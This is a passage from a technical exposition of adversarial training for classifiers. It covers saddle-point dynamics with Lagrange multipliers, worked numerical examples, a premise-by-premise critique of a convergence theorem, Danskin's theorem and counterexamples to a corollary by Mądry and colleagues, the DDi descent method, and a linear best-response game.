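$$u_i\leftarrow u_i+a\big(\nabla_{u}L_i(w,u_i)-v_i\nabla h(u_i)\big)$$

$$v_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;v_i+a\,h(u_i)\big)$$

All the right-hand sides use the values from before the step.

- The weights move down the loss on the currently perturbed inputs, as in ordinary training, but λ scales the length of the step. The bound t rises while λ is above 1 and falls while λ is below 1.
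- The multiplier λ grows while the total loss exceeds t and shrinks while the total loss is smaller than t.
- Each perturbation moves in the direction that raises the loss on its own example. If its multiplier is positive, a second force pushes it towards smaller values of h.
- Each multiplier vᵢ grows while its perturbation is over budget, and shrinks towards zero while the perturbation is within it.

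A single forward-backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and the perturbations. The rules above use all the training data at every step, but for neural networks Esfandiari and colleagues use minibatches. Their convergence proof extends the distance argument for convex-concave functions to this larger set of variables.

### A worked example

Take one training example, one weight w and a one-dimensional perturbation u, with the loss

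$$L(w,u)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2+wu-\tfrac12u^2$$

The loss has second derivative 1 in w and −1 in u, so it is strictly convex in the weight and strictly concave in the perturbation. The budget is |u| ≤ 0.2, which we write as h(u) = u² − 0.04 ≤ 0.

Without perturbations, the best weight is w = 1, where the loss is zero. With the worst perturbation, u = 0.2, the loss at w = 1 is 0.18. The minimax solution is w = 0.8, with a robust loss of 0.16. The full solution is w = 0.8, u = 0.2, v = 1.5, λ = 1 and t = 0.16, and every condition checks out:

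| Condition | Calculation |
|---|---|
| The weight has no reason to move | (w − 1) + u = −0.2 + 0.2 = 0 |
| The bound t does not move | 1 − λ = 0 |
| The loss equals the bound | 0.02 + 0.16 − 0.02 = 0.16 = t |
| The forces on the perturbation cancel | (w − u) − 2uv = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |
| The perturbation is exactly on its budget | 0.2² − 0.04 = 0 |
| Both multipliers are allowed values | λ = 1 ≥ 0 and v = 1.5 ≥ 0 |

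The pair w = 0.8, u = 0.2 is also a saddle point of L itself within the budget. The loss is lowest at w = 0.8 when u is fixed at 0.2. With w fixed at 0.8, the loss rises until u = 0.8, so the largest allowed perturbation, u = 0.2, maximizes it.

The value of v is the rate at which the robust loss grows as the limit on u² is relaxed. For a budget ε below one half, the lowest robust loss in this example is ε − ε². Widening the budget from 0.2 to 0.21 raises this loss from 0.16 to 0.1659, an increase of 0.0059. The limit on u² rises by 0.0041, so with v = 1.5 the predicted increase is 1.5 × 0.0041, or about 0.006.

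The iterations start from the ordinary solution w = 1, with u, v and t at zero and λ at 1, and use steps of size a = 0.1. The last column gives the true robust loss of the current weight, for which u must stay within the budget.

| Step | w | u | v | λ | t | Robust loss of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.180 |
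| 2 | 0.990 | 0.190 | 0.000 | 1.010 | 0.000 | 0.178 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.270 | 0.000 | 1.027 | 0.001 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 0.917 | 0.401 | 0.011 | 1.075 | 0.009 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.732 | 0.559 | 0.109 | 1.211 | 0.074 | 0.162 |
| 20 | 0.556 | 0.428 | 0.342 | 1.285 | 0.344 | 0.190 |
| Solution | 0.800 | 0.200 | 1.500 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

In the first step only the perturbation u changes, rising to 0.1, because the gradient in u is 1 and the gradient in w is zero. The weight w then begins to fall in response. By step 3 the perturbation exceeds its limit, but the multiplier v is still zero because it starts to grow only after a violation. The perturbation peaks at about 0.56, nearly three times its limit.

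The weight passes the correct value of 0.8 shortly after step 8 and keeps going, because it is then responding to a perturbation of more than 0.5. At step 20 it is less robust to perturbations within the actual budget than it was at the start. It recovers only as v builds up. If we hold λ at 1 from step 20, u takes roughly another 340 steps to come within 10% of the budget.

After w and u settle, the bound t and the multiplier λ keep moving. The loss stays at 0.16, and each step changes t − 0.16 by a(λ − 1) and λ − 1 by −a(t − 0.16). These are the descent-ascent steps for f = xy, so t and λ spiral outwards, and the radius grows by about 0.5% per step until λ reaches zero. If the step size shrinks quickly enough, the radius stops growing, but t and λ can still keep circling. The curvature of the loss cannot damp this motion because t enters K linearly.

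Near the solution, the weight still converges as long as λ stays well above zero. Since λ multiplies the entire gradient in w, it changes how fast the weight moves but not where it comes to rest.

### Multipliers or projection

Projection moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For the maximum norm, this is the clipping used in PGD, which takes almost no computation. For a limit on Euclidean length, projection shortens any perturbation that is too long, so one with twice the allowed length is halved.

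A single ellipsoid is not much harder to handle than a ball because, as Diehl notes, a unit ball can represent any ellipsoidal uncertainty. Stretching the coordinates turns the ellipsoid into a ball, and the projection in the new coordinates is again a rescaling.

A perturbation may instead have to lie inside several ellipsoids of different shapes at once, for example when separate limits apply to coarse and fine patterns in an image. In general, no single change of coordinates turns them all into balls. Finding the allowed point nearest to u then means minimising ‖u′ − u‖² over u′ subject to all the limits, a constrained optimisation problem that recurs for every image at every step. Projecting onto one ellipsoid after another leads towards the intersection, but usually not to the point in it nearest to u.

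Multipliers avoid this problem. Each ellipsoid gets its own function h and multiplier, and an update needs only the value and gradient of each h at the current perturbation. Esfandiari and colleagues give this as the reason for using multipliers, with intersections of ellipsoids as their example. The advantage is therefore largest for budgets that few people currently use. Under the usual maximum-norm budget, clipping is simpler and exact.

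The maximum norm is also awkward for multipliers. If h is the largest change minus ε, its gradient involves only the colour value with the largest change, so a single multiplier acts on only one colour value at a time. Giving every colour value its own multiplier solves this, but on CIFAR-10 it would require storing another 154 million numbers.

What multipliers give up is the guarantee that the budget holds at every step. It holds only in the limit, if the system converges. Esfandiari and colleagues plot the perturbations during training, and some of them exceed the budget of 0.03. This has several consequences:

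- The network trains on attacks stronger than those it is meant to resist. In the worked example, the loss on unperturbed input is 0.02 at the solution but 0.099 at step 20.
- The training loss is no longer a lower bound on the robust loss, as it is with PGD. At step 10 the training loss is 0.289, while the robust loss of the same weight is 0.162.
- Training always stops after finitely many steps, and nothing ensures that the perturbations are within the budget by then.

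How fast the multipliers act also depends on how one writes the budget. The conditions u² − 0.04 ≤ 0 and 25u² − 1 ≤ 0 allow the same perturbations, but with the second form v grows 25 times as fast for a given violation, and each unit of v pushes back 25 times as hard. This matters for images because the numbers are small. With a budget of 0.03, a colour value that has changed by 0.06 exceeds the squared limit by only 0.0027, so at a = 0.1 its multiplier would gain 0.00027 per step. Scaling h up corrects this, but it adds a factor to tune, which clipping does not have. If the factor is too large, the perturbation overshoots in the other direction.

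For budgets with an easy projection, Esfandiari and colleagues therefore also use a version called SSDS-p, which projects the perturbations into the budget.

### Dropping the multipliers

Both kinds of multiplier can be removed. Setting λ to its known solution value of 1 turns t + λ(ΣLᵢ − t) into ΣLᵢ, so t cancels and needs no update. Removing the vᵢ as well leaves two rules:

$$w\leftarrow w-a\sum_i\nabla_w L_i(w,u_i),\qquad u_i\leftarrow u_i+a\,\nabla_{u}L_i(w,u_i)$$

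This is gradient descent-ascent, the plain form of saddle-point dynamics. When the gradients come from random minibatches, it is called stochastic gradient descent-ascent (SGDA). Esfandiari and colleagues describe SGDA as SSDS without the multipliers.

SGDA still needs a way to enforce the budget. In the worked example, without v or a projection, it converges to w = 0.5 and u = 0.5. Within the intended budget, that weight has a robust loss of 0.205, worse than the 0.18 of ordinary training. If we clip u to [−0.2, 0.2] after every step, u reaches its limit at step 3 and stays there. From then on, the distance between w and 0.8 shrinks by 10% per step. At step 20, w is 0.829, compared with 0.556 for the version with multipliers.

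Fixing λ also removes the difficulty that made Ebrahimi and colleagues avoid the gradient of the Lagrangian. The product λL is not jointly concave in λ and u, but with λ = 1 only L remains, and L is concave in u whenever the original problem is convex-concave. In a general robust problem, λ is unknown and the system has to find it. In adversarial training, its value is known in advance, so letting λ vary adds the circling with t without changing the solution. The final values of the multipliers vᵢ, however, depend on the weights and the data, and these multipliers are needed wherever projection is difficult.

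## The convergence theorem, premise by premise

The convergence theorem of Esfandiari and colleagues concerns the full system, in which t, λ and the multipliers v change along with the weights and perturbations. Some of its premises fail for neural networks, and some steps of its proof need repair even for problems that satisfy the premises.

### What the theorem states

At each step the algorithm draws one training example at random, with index ξ. Its updates follow a slightly different Lagrangian from the one derived above, because λ also multiplies the budget terms:

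$$\mathcal{L}=t+\lambda\Big(L_\xi(w,u_\xi)-t-\sum_{i=1}^N v_i\,h(u_i)\Big)$$

The multiplier λ therefore moves by the step size times the whole bracket, and each vᵢ moves by the step size times λh(uᵢ). This leaves the best weights unchanged, since λ = 1 and every vᵢh(uᵢ) = 0 at a solution. The bound t now settles at the average worst-case loss instead of the total, because one random example replaces the whole training set.

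Each step updates all N perturbations and their multipliers but uses only the drawn example to update the weights, so on CIFAR-10 one weight update requires gradients for 50,000 images. For networks, Esfandiari and colleagues therefore use a minibatch variant, which is not the algorithm in the theorem.

The theorem has four premises:

1. Each budget function h is convex.
2. For every example, the loss is convex in the weights and strictly concave in the perturbation.
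3. The solution value λ* is above zero.
4. The step size is αₖ = γₖ/‖T(zₖ)‖, where zₖ collects all the variables and T(zₖ) their update directions. The positive numbers γₖ have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite one.

The conclusion is

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[(w_k,t_k)]=(w^*,t^*),\qquad \lim_{k\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[u_k]=u^*$$

The expectation is over all random draws up to step k. The expected weights, bound and perturbations converge to the saddle point.

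Dividing by ‖T(zₖ)‖ gives every step the length γₖ, or less if a multiplier stops at zero. The infinite sum of the γₖ lets the system travel any distance, and the finite sum of their squares limits its total overshoot. The choice γₖ = 1/k meets both conditions. With 1/√k the squares add up to infinity, and with 1/k² the steps have a finite sum, so the system might stop short of the solution.

### How the proof works

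The proof first shows that the Lagrangian has a saddle point, with w, t and v on the minimising side and λ and u on the maximising side:

$$\mathcal{L}(w^*,t^*,v^*;\lambda,u)\le\mathcal{L}(w^*,t^*,v^*;\lambda^*,u^*)\le\mathcal{L}(w,t,v;\lambda^*,u^*)$$

The minimax theorem doesn't give this directly, because the Lagrangian is not jointly concave in λ and u. In the worked example with one weight, setting w, t and v to their solution values turns the Lagrangian into 0.16 − 2λ(u − 0.2)². This equals 0.16 at λ = 0, u = 1.2 and at λ = 2, u = 0.2, but −0.34 halfway between those points, where a jointly concave function would be at least 0.16.

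Even so, the expression is at most 0.16 for every λ ≥ 0, and it equals 0.16 at the solution. The same holds in general because, with the right multipliers v*, the bracket in the Lagrangian is concave in u and has a maximum of zero, so multiplying it by a non-negative λ cannot make it positive. The second inequality follows from convexity in the weights and from h(u*) ≤ 0.

The second part of the proof follows a weighted squared distance to the saddle point:

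$$V=\tfrac12\Big(\|w-w^*\|^2+(t-t^*)^2+(\lambda-\lambda^*)^2+\lambda^*\|u-u^*\|^2+\|v-v^*\|^2\Big)$$

The weight λ* is there because the perturbation update leaves out the factor λ. With this weight, the tangent bounds used earlier for convex-concave functions cancel as before, and the continuous flow lowers V at a rate of at least

$$G=\mathcal{L}(w,t,v;\lambda^*,u^*)-\mathcal{L}(w^*,t^*,v^*;\lambda,u)\;\ge\;0$$

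The theorem needs the third premise because V would not depend on the perturbations if λ* were zero. Adversarial training always satisfies this premise because λ* = 1, which makes V half the ordinary squared distance.

A discrete step adds an overshoot, and the normalised step size makes that overshoot easy to bound:

$$V_{k+1}\le V_k-\alpha_k G_k+\tfrac12\gamma_k^2$$

Summing over all steps bounds both V and the total of αₖGₖ, because the squares γₖ² have a finite sum. Since V is bounded, the variables and their update directions are bounded too, so the αₖ still add up to infinity. Gₖ therefore cannot stay above a fixed positive number forever. If G vanishes only at the solution, the system must come arbitrarily close to it.

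### Convexity and concavity in actual models

The first premise holds for every budget that limits a norm, including the maximum norm, and for the ellipsoids that motivated the multipliers.

The loss is not convex in a network's weights, as Esfandiari and colleagues state explicitly. One example is a model that multiplies an input of 1 by w₁ and then by w₂, and uses the logistic loss for label 1. The loss is 0.313 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), because the two signs cancel, but 0.693 at their midpoint, (0, 0). A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Larger networks have many more symmetries of this kind, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the network's output.

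Esfandiari and colleagues add that weaker assumptions could still give a weaker form of convergence, but the theorem does not include such a result.

Strict concavity in the perturbation fails much earlier, even for logistic regression, whose loss is convex in the weights. Take one weight w, an input x and the label y = 1. The model predicts the correct label with probability s = 1/(1 + e^(−w(x+u))), and the loss is −log s. Its derivatives in u are

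$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=-w(1-s),\qquad \frac{\partial^2L}{\partial u^2}=w^2s(1-s)$$

For w = 2, x = 1 and u = 0, the probability s is 0.881 and the second derivative is 4 × 0.881 × 0.119, or about 0.42. The second derivative is positive for every u unless w is zero, so the loss is strictly convex in the perturbation, whereas the theorem requires strict concavity.

This does not make robust logistic regression hard. The first derivative never changes sign, so for a positive weight, ascent with clipping moves u steadily to −ε, the worst perturbation. The robust loss is still convex in the weights, and if it has a minimum, a saddle point exists. Strict concavity is sufficient for the proof but not necessary for a problem to be easy.

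Networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, fail the premise for the same reason as logistic regression. With the weights fixed, the network's final scores are linear in u within any region of input space where no unit switches between zero and positive output. Cross-entropy is a convex function of those scores, so the loss is convex in u there. These regions and their boundaries make up the entire input space, so the loss is not strictly concave around any point inside a region. Training longer or using a larger network cannot change this, but a penalty on the perturbation can add the missing concavity.

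The saddle point also has to exist at finite weights, and cross-entropy can prevent this. Suppose a network classifies every training image correctly under every allowed perturbation. Doubling the weights and biases of its final layer doubles the gaps between the scores and lowers every worst-case loss. Repeating this brings the robust loss closer to zero, but no finite weights reach zero, so there is no w* to converge to. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, removes this obstacle.

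### The bound t never settles

The remaining difficulties concern the proof itself. They come from checking its steps against its assumptions, not from a published critique.

The last step requires G to vanish only at the solution. Esfandiari and colleagues formally assume only convexity in the minimising variables, but a remark accompanying their proof assumes strict convexity. The objective in the reformulated problem is t, which is linear and therefore not strictly convex. With λ* = 1, the first term of G contains t − t, so t drops out of G. Once the perturbations are correct, λ drops out as well. G can therefore be zero while t and λ are both wrong.

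The worked example provides a counterexample. It has a single training example, so the run is deterministic and equals its expectation. The loss is strictly convex in w and strictly concave in u, and all four premises hold. If every variable starts at its solution value except t, which starts at 0.26 instead of 0.16, then w, u and v never move, while (t, λ) circles around (0.16, 1) as it did earlier. Each step increases the squared distance from that point by exactly γₖ². With γₖ = 0.1/k, the distance grows from 0.1 towards 0.163. The circling never ends, but the step count grows about 27,000-fold from one turn to the next, so a real run would appear to have settled at the wrong value.

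Read literally, then, the theorem is false for t. This agrees with a general result in *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues, 2018) about mirror descent, a family of methods that includes projected descent-ascent. On a bilinear function whose saddle point lies inside the allowed region, mirror descent never converges unless it starts at the saddle point, even if the steps shrink.

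No better analysis can rescue the claim about t, but the classifier does not use t, and fixing λ at 1 removes both variables.

### One solution for every random draw

The weight update uses one random example, so its direction contains noise. To deal with this, the proof by Esfandiari and colleagues requires the two saddle inequalities to hold for every possible draw ξ, with the same solution each time. That is far stronger than the stated premises:

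- The weights w* would have to minimise the perturbed loss of each example separately, when ordinarily they only minimise the average.
- Every example would need the same worst-case loss. For each draw the Lagrangian is linear in λ, and λ* = 1 can be its maximum over λ ≥ 0 only if the slope is zero, which means that the loss of that example equals t*.
- No budget could be binding on an example that was not drawn. The sampled Lagrangian contains one example's loss but everyone's budget terms, so shrinking the perturbation of an undrawn example would raise it whenever that example's multiplier is positive.

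The first condition can fail with just two training examples, one with the loss from the worked example, ½(w − 1)² + wu − ½u², and the other with its mirror image, ½(w + 1)² + wu − ½u². By symmetry, the best weight for the average loss is w = 0, where both perturbations are zero and both losses are 0.5. The average loss has a saddle point there, and all the premises hold. But increasing w from 0 lowers the first example's loss, while decreasing it lowers the second's. No weight satisfies the inequalities for both draws.

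If the inequalities held for every draw, each random step would pull towards the same solution, and noise would hardly matter. A network that could reduce the worst-case loss on every training example almost to zero would come close to this case, but the theorem does not assume such a fit.

The standard remedy is to require the inequalities only on average. Mertikopoulos and colleagues assume that the noisy gradient is correct on average and has a bounded mean square. The noise then cancels over many steps, and its remaining effect at each step is proportional to γₖ², so the sum of these effects is finite. Under these assumptions, ordinary stochastic steps converge to w = 0 in the example with two losses.

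For SSDS the remedy requires a change to the step size. If the algorithm computes ‖T(zₖ)‖ from the drawn example, dividing by it shortens the steps of examples with large gradients, and the average step no longer points along the average gradient. Suppose w is the only variable and three examples have losses ½(w − c)², where c is 0, 0 and 3. The average loss is lowest at w = 1. With normalised steps, each draw moves w by the same distance, and two of the three examples move it towards 0, so w ends up at 0, the median. In SSDS the norm covers many other variables, so the bias may be much smaller, but the proof must still account for it. Choosing the step sizes in advance avoids the problem, as does computing the norm from all the data, though the latter requires the loss gradients of all N examples with respect to the weights as well.

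### From a bounded sum to a converging run

Even without noise, Gₖ need not tend to zero when the sum of αₖGₖ is finite. Suppose αₖ = 1/k, and Gₖ is 1 when k is a perfect square and 0 otherwise. The sum is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite, yet Gₖ equals 1 infinitely often. The bound shows only that Gₖ tends to zero along some subsequence of steps.

A standard argument closes this gap. By the one-step inequality, Vₖ plus half the sum of all the remaining γⱼ² never increases. This total therefore converges, and since the remaining sum goes to zero, Vₖ converges too. If V also goes to zero along a subsequence, its limit must be zero, and the whole sequence converges. Mertikopoulos and colleagues use the same two-part argument for noisy runs. The argument requires G to vanish only at the solution, so it works only after t and λ have been removed.

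The theorem also concerns expectations, but someone who trains a network gets a single run. Suppose that half of all runs end at w* + 1 and the other half at w* − 1. The expected weight is exactly w*, but no run ends there. One could average the final weights of many runs if the loss were convex, but with a network this can fail badly. For the model with two weights, averaging (1, 1) and (−1, −1) gives a model whose output is always zero.

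For single runs, Mertikopoulos and colleagues state a stronger theorem. If the function is strictly convex in one variable and strictly concave in the other, and both variables range over closed, bounded, convex sets, then noisy descent-ascent converges with probability one to the unique saddle point. The step sizes must satisfy the same two sum conditions as the γₖ in SSDS.

That proof also has a gap. In *On the modes of convergence of Stochastic Optimistic Mirror Descent*, Ma, Aeron and Mansour (2019) found that its argument for convergence with probability one was not fully justified. After filling in the details, they could prove only convergence with high probability. For any tolerance and any failure probability δ, the run eventually stays within the tolerance of a solution with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the sum of the squared step sizes is within a bound proportional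 to δ.

When there is only one saddle point, however, their weaker result seems to imply the stronger one. The sum of the squared step sizes from step m onwards becomes arbitrarily small as m grows. Applying the result of Ma and colleagues from a late enough step therefore covers every δ and every tolerance, whatever the early steps were. The probability that a run fails to converge is then below every positive δ, so it is zero.

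The repaired theorem covers SGDA with projection, which is simpler than SSDS and which Esfandiari and colleagues treat as a baseline. It fixes λ at 1, projects the perturbations into the budget, keeps the weights in a bounded set and uses step sizes chosen in advance. The multipliers vᵢ need a further argument, because G does not depend on vᵢ when the corresponding budget is binding. For the continuous flow, Cherukuri and colleagues handled variables that enter linearly by showing that curvature elsewhere rules out lasting motion. A similar argument looks feasible for small noisy steps and might also cover the minibatch variant, which updates each perturbation only when its image is sampled.

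None of these repairs makes the loss convex in the weights or concave in the perturbations, and a better proof of the same theorem would still need both properties.

### What lies outside the theorem

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, but because no step is longer than γₖ, we can calculate the minimum number of steps needed to cover a given distance. With γₖ = 1/k, a distance of 10 takes at least 12,367 steps, and a distance of 20 takes at least about 272 million.

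The distances are longer for CIFAR-10. If the worst perturbations change every colour value of every training image by the full budget of 0.03, they are about 372 away from the starting point of zero. The system would need about 10¹⁶¹ steps to get there with γₖ = 1/k, but could do it in 23 with γₖ = 100/k. The theorem applies to both choices and gives no reason to prefer the second.

Like any result about the robust objective, the theorem covers neither new images nor changes outside the budget.

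## What standard adversarial training guarantees

The convergence theorem for SSDS requires a loss that is concave in the perturbation. Standard adversarial training, which finishes its PGD attack before each weight update, seems to avoid this requirement. If the attack finds the exact worst perturbation for the current weights, the attacker drops out of the problem, and only an ordinary minimisation over the weights remains. For a single training example, the function to minimise is the robust loss

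$$\varphi(w)=\max_{\|u\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(w,u)$$

This approach makes sense even when no saddle point exists. But gradient descent on φ requires the gradient of a maximum, and the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change.

### Danskin's theorem

A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s supplies the gradient. Suppose the allowed perturbations form a closed, bounded set, and the gradient of L in w exists and varies continuously with w and u. Let U*(w) be the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. As the weights start to move in a direction d, the robust loss changes at the rate

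$$\varphi'(w;d)=\max_{u\in U^*(w)} d^\top\nabla_w L(w,u)$$

If only one perturbation u* attains the maximum at w, φ has an ordinary gradient there, equal to ∇_w L(w, u*). One can treat u* as a constant when computing this gradient because it is already the attacker's best choice, and readjusting it after a small change in w gains almost nothing.

The earlier example with L = ½(w − 1)² + wu − ½u² and a budget of 0.2 illustrates this. At w = 0.1, the worst perturbation is u = 0.1, and it changes at the same rate as w. Holding u fixed gives the gradient (w − 1) + u = −0.8. Substituting u = w before differentiating gives φ = ½(w − 1)² + ½w², whose derivative at w = 0.1 is also −0.8.

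Mądry and colleagues drew a corollary from the theorem to justify their training loop. According to the corollary, if the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is nonzero at any perturbation that attains the maximum, a small enough step against that gradient lowers the robust loss. The corollary does not require the worst perturbation to be unique.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that networks violate other premises of Danskin's theorem. ReLU units and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values) put kinks in the loss, but the kinks have zero volume, so training should almost never land exactly on one. A bigger problem is that the attack, PGD, finds local maxima. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply for this reason. According to *Optimization and Optimizers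 for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), people usually stop the search before it reaches even a local maximum.

Mądry and colleagues took five images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. So a single run of PGD probably gets close to the highest loss that any gradient-based attack would find, although an isolated higher peak could still exist. The loss on attacked training images also fell steadily during training.

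The same experiment suggests that the worst-case perturbation may not be unique. The perturbations that PGD found were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the loss dipped on the line between any two of them, so they were separate local maxima with nearly equal loss. In the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher also shows that perturbations from different starting points stay well apart and concludes that they are typically not unique.

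### When several perturbations are equally bad

The corollary is false without the uniqueness assumption. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) constructed a counterexample in which a gradient descent step computed at an exact worst perturbation increases the robust loss at any learning rate.

Cevher (2023), a co-author of that paper, gives a simple example in the lecture slides *Mathematics of Data*. Let L = wu with u between −1 and 1, so that the robust loss is φ(w) = |w|. At w = 0, every u attains the maximum. If the attack returns u = 1, the gradient in w is 1, and a descent step of size a moves the weight to w = −a, which raises the robust loss from 0 to a. The example is a little unfair because no step from w = 0 could reduce the robust loss.

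With two weights, the step can fail even when improvement is possible. Take

$$L(w,u)=\tfrac12w_1^2+2w_2u+u^2,\qquad |u|\le1$$

The loss is convex in u, so its maximum is at u = 1 or u = −1, and the robust loss is ½w₁² + 2|w₂| + 1. At w = (1, 0) both perturbations give a loss of 1.5. The gradient in the weights is (1, 2) for u = 1 and (1, −2) for u = −1. With a step size of 0.1, the outcomes are:

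| Weights | w | Loss at u = 1 | Loss at u = −1 | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| After a step against the gradient at u = 1 | (0.9, −0.2) | 1.005 | 1.805 | 1.805 |
| After a step against the average of the two gradients | (0.9, 0) | 1.405 | 1.405 | 1.405 |

The first kind of step lowers the loss at the perturbation it trained on but raises it at the other one. A smaller step doesn't help, because the robust loss rises by 3a + a²/2 for every step size a.

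The corollary's proof contains an error. Let g be the gradient at the chosen perturbation. Danskin's formula with d = g gives a rate of at least ‖g‖², so moving along g raises the robust loss. Mądry and colleagues inferred that moving against g lowers it. That would follow if φ were differentiable, but Danskin's theorem gives only a one-sided rate, and a function such as |w| rises from zero in both directions. For d = −g, the formula takes the maximum over all the worst perturbations, so the rate is positive if the gradient at any of them makes an obtuse angle with g. Here, the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2) have inner product −3, so moving against either one raises the robust loss.

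Even if exact ties almost never happen, near ties cause much the same trouble. At w = (1, 0.01), the worst perturbation is unique (u = 1, with a loss of 1.52) and the corollary holds, but only steps smaller than about 0.013 lower the robust loss. An attack could also return u = −1, a local maximum with a loss of 1.48, and the step against its gradient raises the robust loss at every step size. Tightly clustered losses therefore don't guarantee a good weight update.

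Mądry and colleagues argued that adversarial training helps even when PGD finds only a local maximum, because the perturbation it finds is the worst one in a small region around it, and the update therefore makes progress against attacks from that region. This holds if the maximum in the region is unique, but the robust loss covers the whole perturbation budget and can still rise. In the table, the loss at u = 1 falls by almost 0.5 while the robust loss rises by 0.3.

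But a step that raises the robust loss can still be useful. In the example, the best weights are (0, 0), and the step from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.2) reduces the squared distance to them from 1 to 0.85. The next attack finds u = −1, and the next step reaches (0.81, 0), where the robust loss is 1.328, well below the initial 1.5. Two steps that each favour one perturbation add up to roughly two steps along the average.

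This works whenever the loss is convex in the weights. By the version of Danskin's theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), the gradient at any worst perturbation is then a subgradient of φ, the slope of a plane that touches the graph of φ at w and lies on or below it everywhere else. The tangent argument for saddle-point dynamics therefore applies to φ, so small enough steps reduce the distance to the best weights, even when they raise the robust loss. The weights end up zigzagging near the solution if the step size is fixed, and converge to it if the steps shrink suitably. This argument, too, fails for networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights.

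The example also shows why one might solve the attack first. The example has no saddle point, since for u fixed at 1 the loss keeps falling as w₂ decreases. Standard training with a step size of 0.1 nevertheless keeps w₂ between −0.2 and 0.2. In coupled dynamics, the attack changes too slowly to do this. In the continuous flow, once u reaches 1 it stays there until w₂ has passed −1, and once u reaches −1 it stays there until w₂ has passed 1. Unless it starts exactly at w₂ = u = 0, the flow keeps returning to weights with a robust loss above 3, although the best possible value is 1.

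### Combining several attacks

Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected update, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It runs M attacks from different starting points and computes the gradient in the weights for each. It then looks for the shortest weighted average of these gradients g₁, …, g_M:

$$g=\sum_{m=1}^M\alpha_m g_m,\qquad \alpha=\arg\min_{\alpha_m\ge0,\;\sum\alpha_m=1}\Big\|\sum_{m=1}^M\alpha_m g_m\Big\|^2$$

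The network's weights take a step in the direction −g/‖g‖, where g is the shortest weighted average of the gradients g_m. Each g_m has an inner product with g of at least ‖g‖², because otherwise giving that g_m more weight would make the average shorter. A small step against a nonzero g therefore lowers the loss at all M perturbations. In the example, the shortest average of (1, 2) and (1, −2) is (1, 0), and a step of 0.1 without the normalisation gives the last row of the table. If the shortest average is zero, no direction lowers all the losses to first order.

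The method can only account for perturbations that its attacks find. With K steps per attack, it also needs about M(K + 1) forward-backward passes per update, M times as many as standard adversarial training.

On a synthetic problem, DDi gave better directions than PGD. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues report that with DDi, robustness rose faster early in training and training was more stable, but only for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (which rescales a network's internal values using the statistics of the current minibatch). PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which most image classifiers in this field use. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain this. Cevher adds that, in practice, the lack of descent does not seem to matter.

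The zigzag in the example suggests one possible reason. Training takes many small steps, each with new random starting points for PGD, so successive updates may do the averaging that DDi does within one update. Nobody has shown that this happens in ReLU networks.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) later tested DDi on a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Under one word-substitution attack, accuracy was 17.8% with ordinary training and 56.5% with DDi. Almost all of this gain disappeared when the attacker rescaled the model's scores during the search, which reduced DDi's accuracy to 18.4%. Dividing each gradient by its length had made the model extremely confident, with an average confidence of 99.97% on unaltered reviews. Its output probabilities therefore hardly changed when the text did, so the original attack could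 not use them to choose substitutions. Ordinary training with the same normalisation produced a similar false gain, so the gain came from the normalisation rather than the choice of direction.

### A linear game in which the weights keep flipping

Danskin's theorem covers one small step against the current attack. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, by Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), studies what happens when the model instead trains to completion against each attack. The two sides then alternate full best responses. The attacker finds the worst perturbations for the last model, then training finds the best weights for those perturbations, and so on.

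Their model is about as simple as a classifier can be. The label y is 1 or −1, the prediction is the sign of w·x, and the objective is the hinge loss with a penalty on large weights:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;1-y\,w^\top(x+u))\big]+\tfrac{c}{2}\|w\|^2$$

Given the label y, the features are independent, and feature i has mean yμᵢ. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then move its mean to zero or beyond. The hinge loss is zero once an input is classified correctly with a margin of at least 1. As in logistic regression, the worst perturbation shifts each feature by ε in the direction that favours the wrong class.

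A feature's weight can alternate in sign when the feature has mean 0.01 for the class y = 1 and the attacker has a budget of 0.02. If the weight is positive, the attacker subtracts 0.02, which leaves an attacked mean of −0.01. The feature then points to the wrong class, so the best weight is negative (or zero). If the weight is negative, the attacker adds 0.02, the mean becomes 0.03, and the best weight is positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved this for every non-robust feature in the game: if its weight is positive in one round, it is at most zero in the next, and the other way round.

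We can calculate the size of the swings for a model with only this feature. Let c = 1, and suppose that all margins stay below 1, so that the hinge is never flat. If m is the attacked mean, the average loss is 1 − wm + ½w², which is smallest at w = m. Starting from ordinary training, the weight is 0.01 at first, then alternates between −0.01 and 0.03 forever.

The flipping would be harmless if the non-robust weights shrank to zero, but Balcan and colleagues proved that they don't always do so. They considered data with one strong feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weak ones, whose means are less than half the budget. If there are enough weak features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the model puts a substantial share of its weight on the weak features in every round. Since these weights keep changing sign, the model never converges.

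### The saddle point that best responses miss

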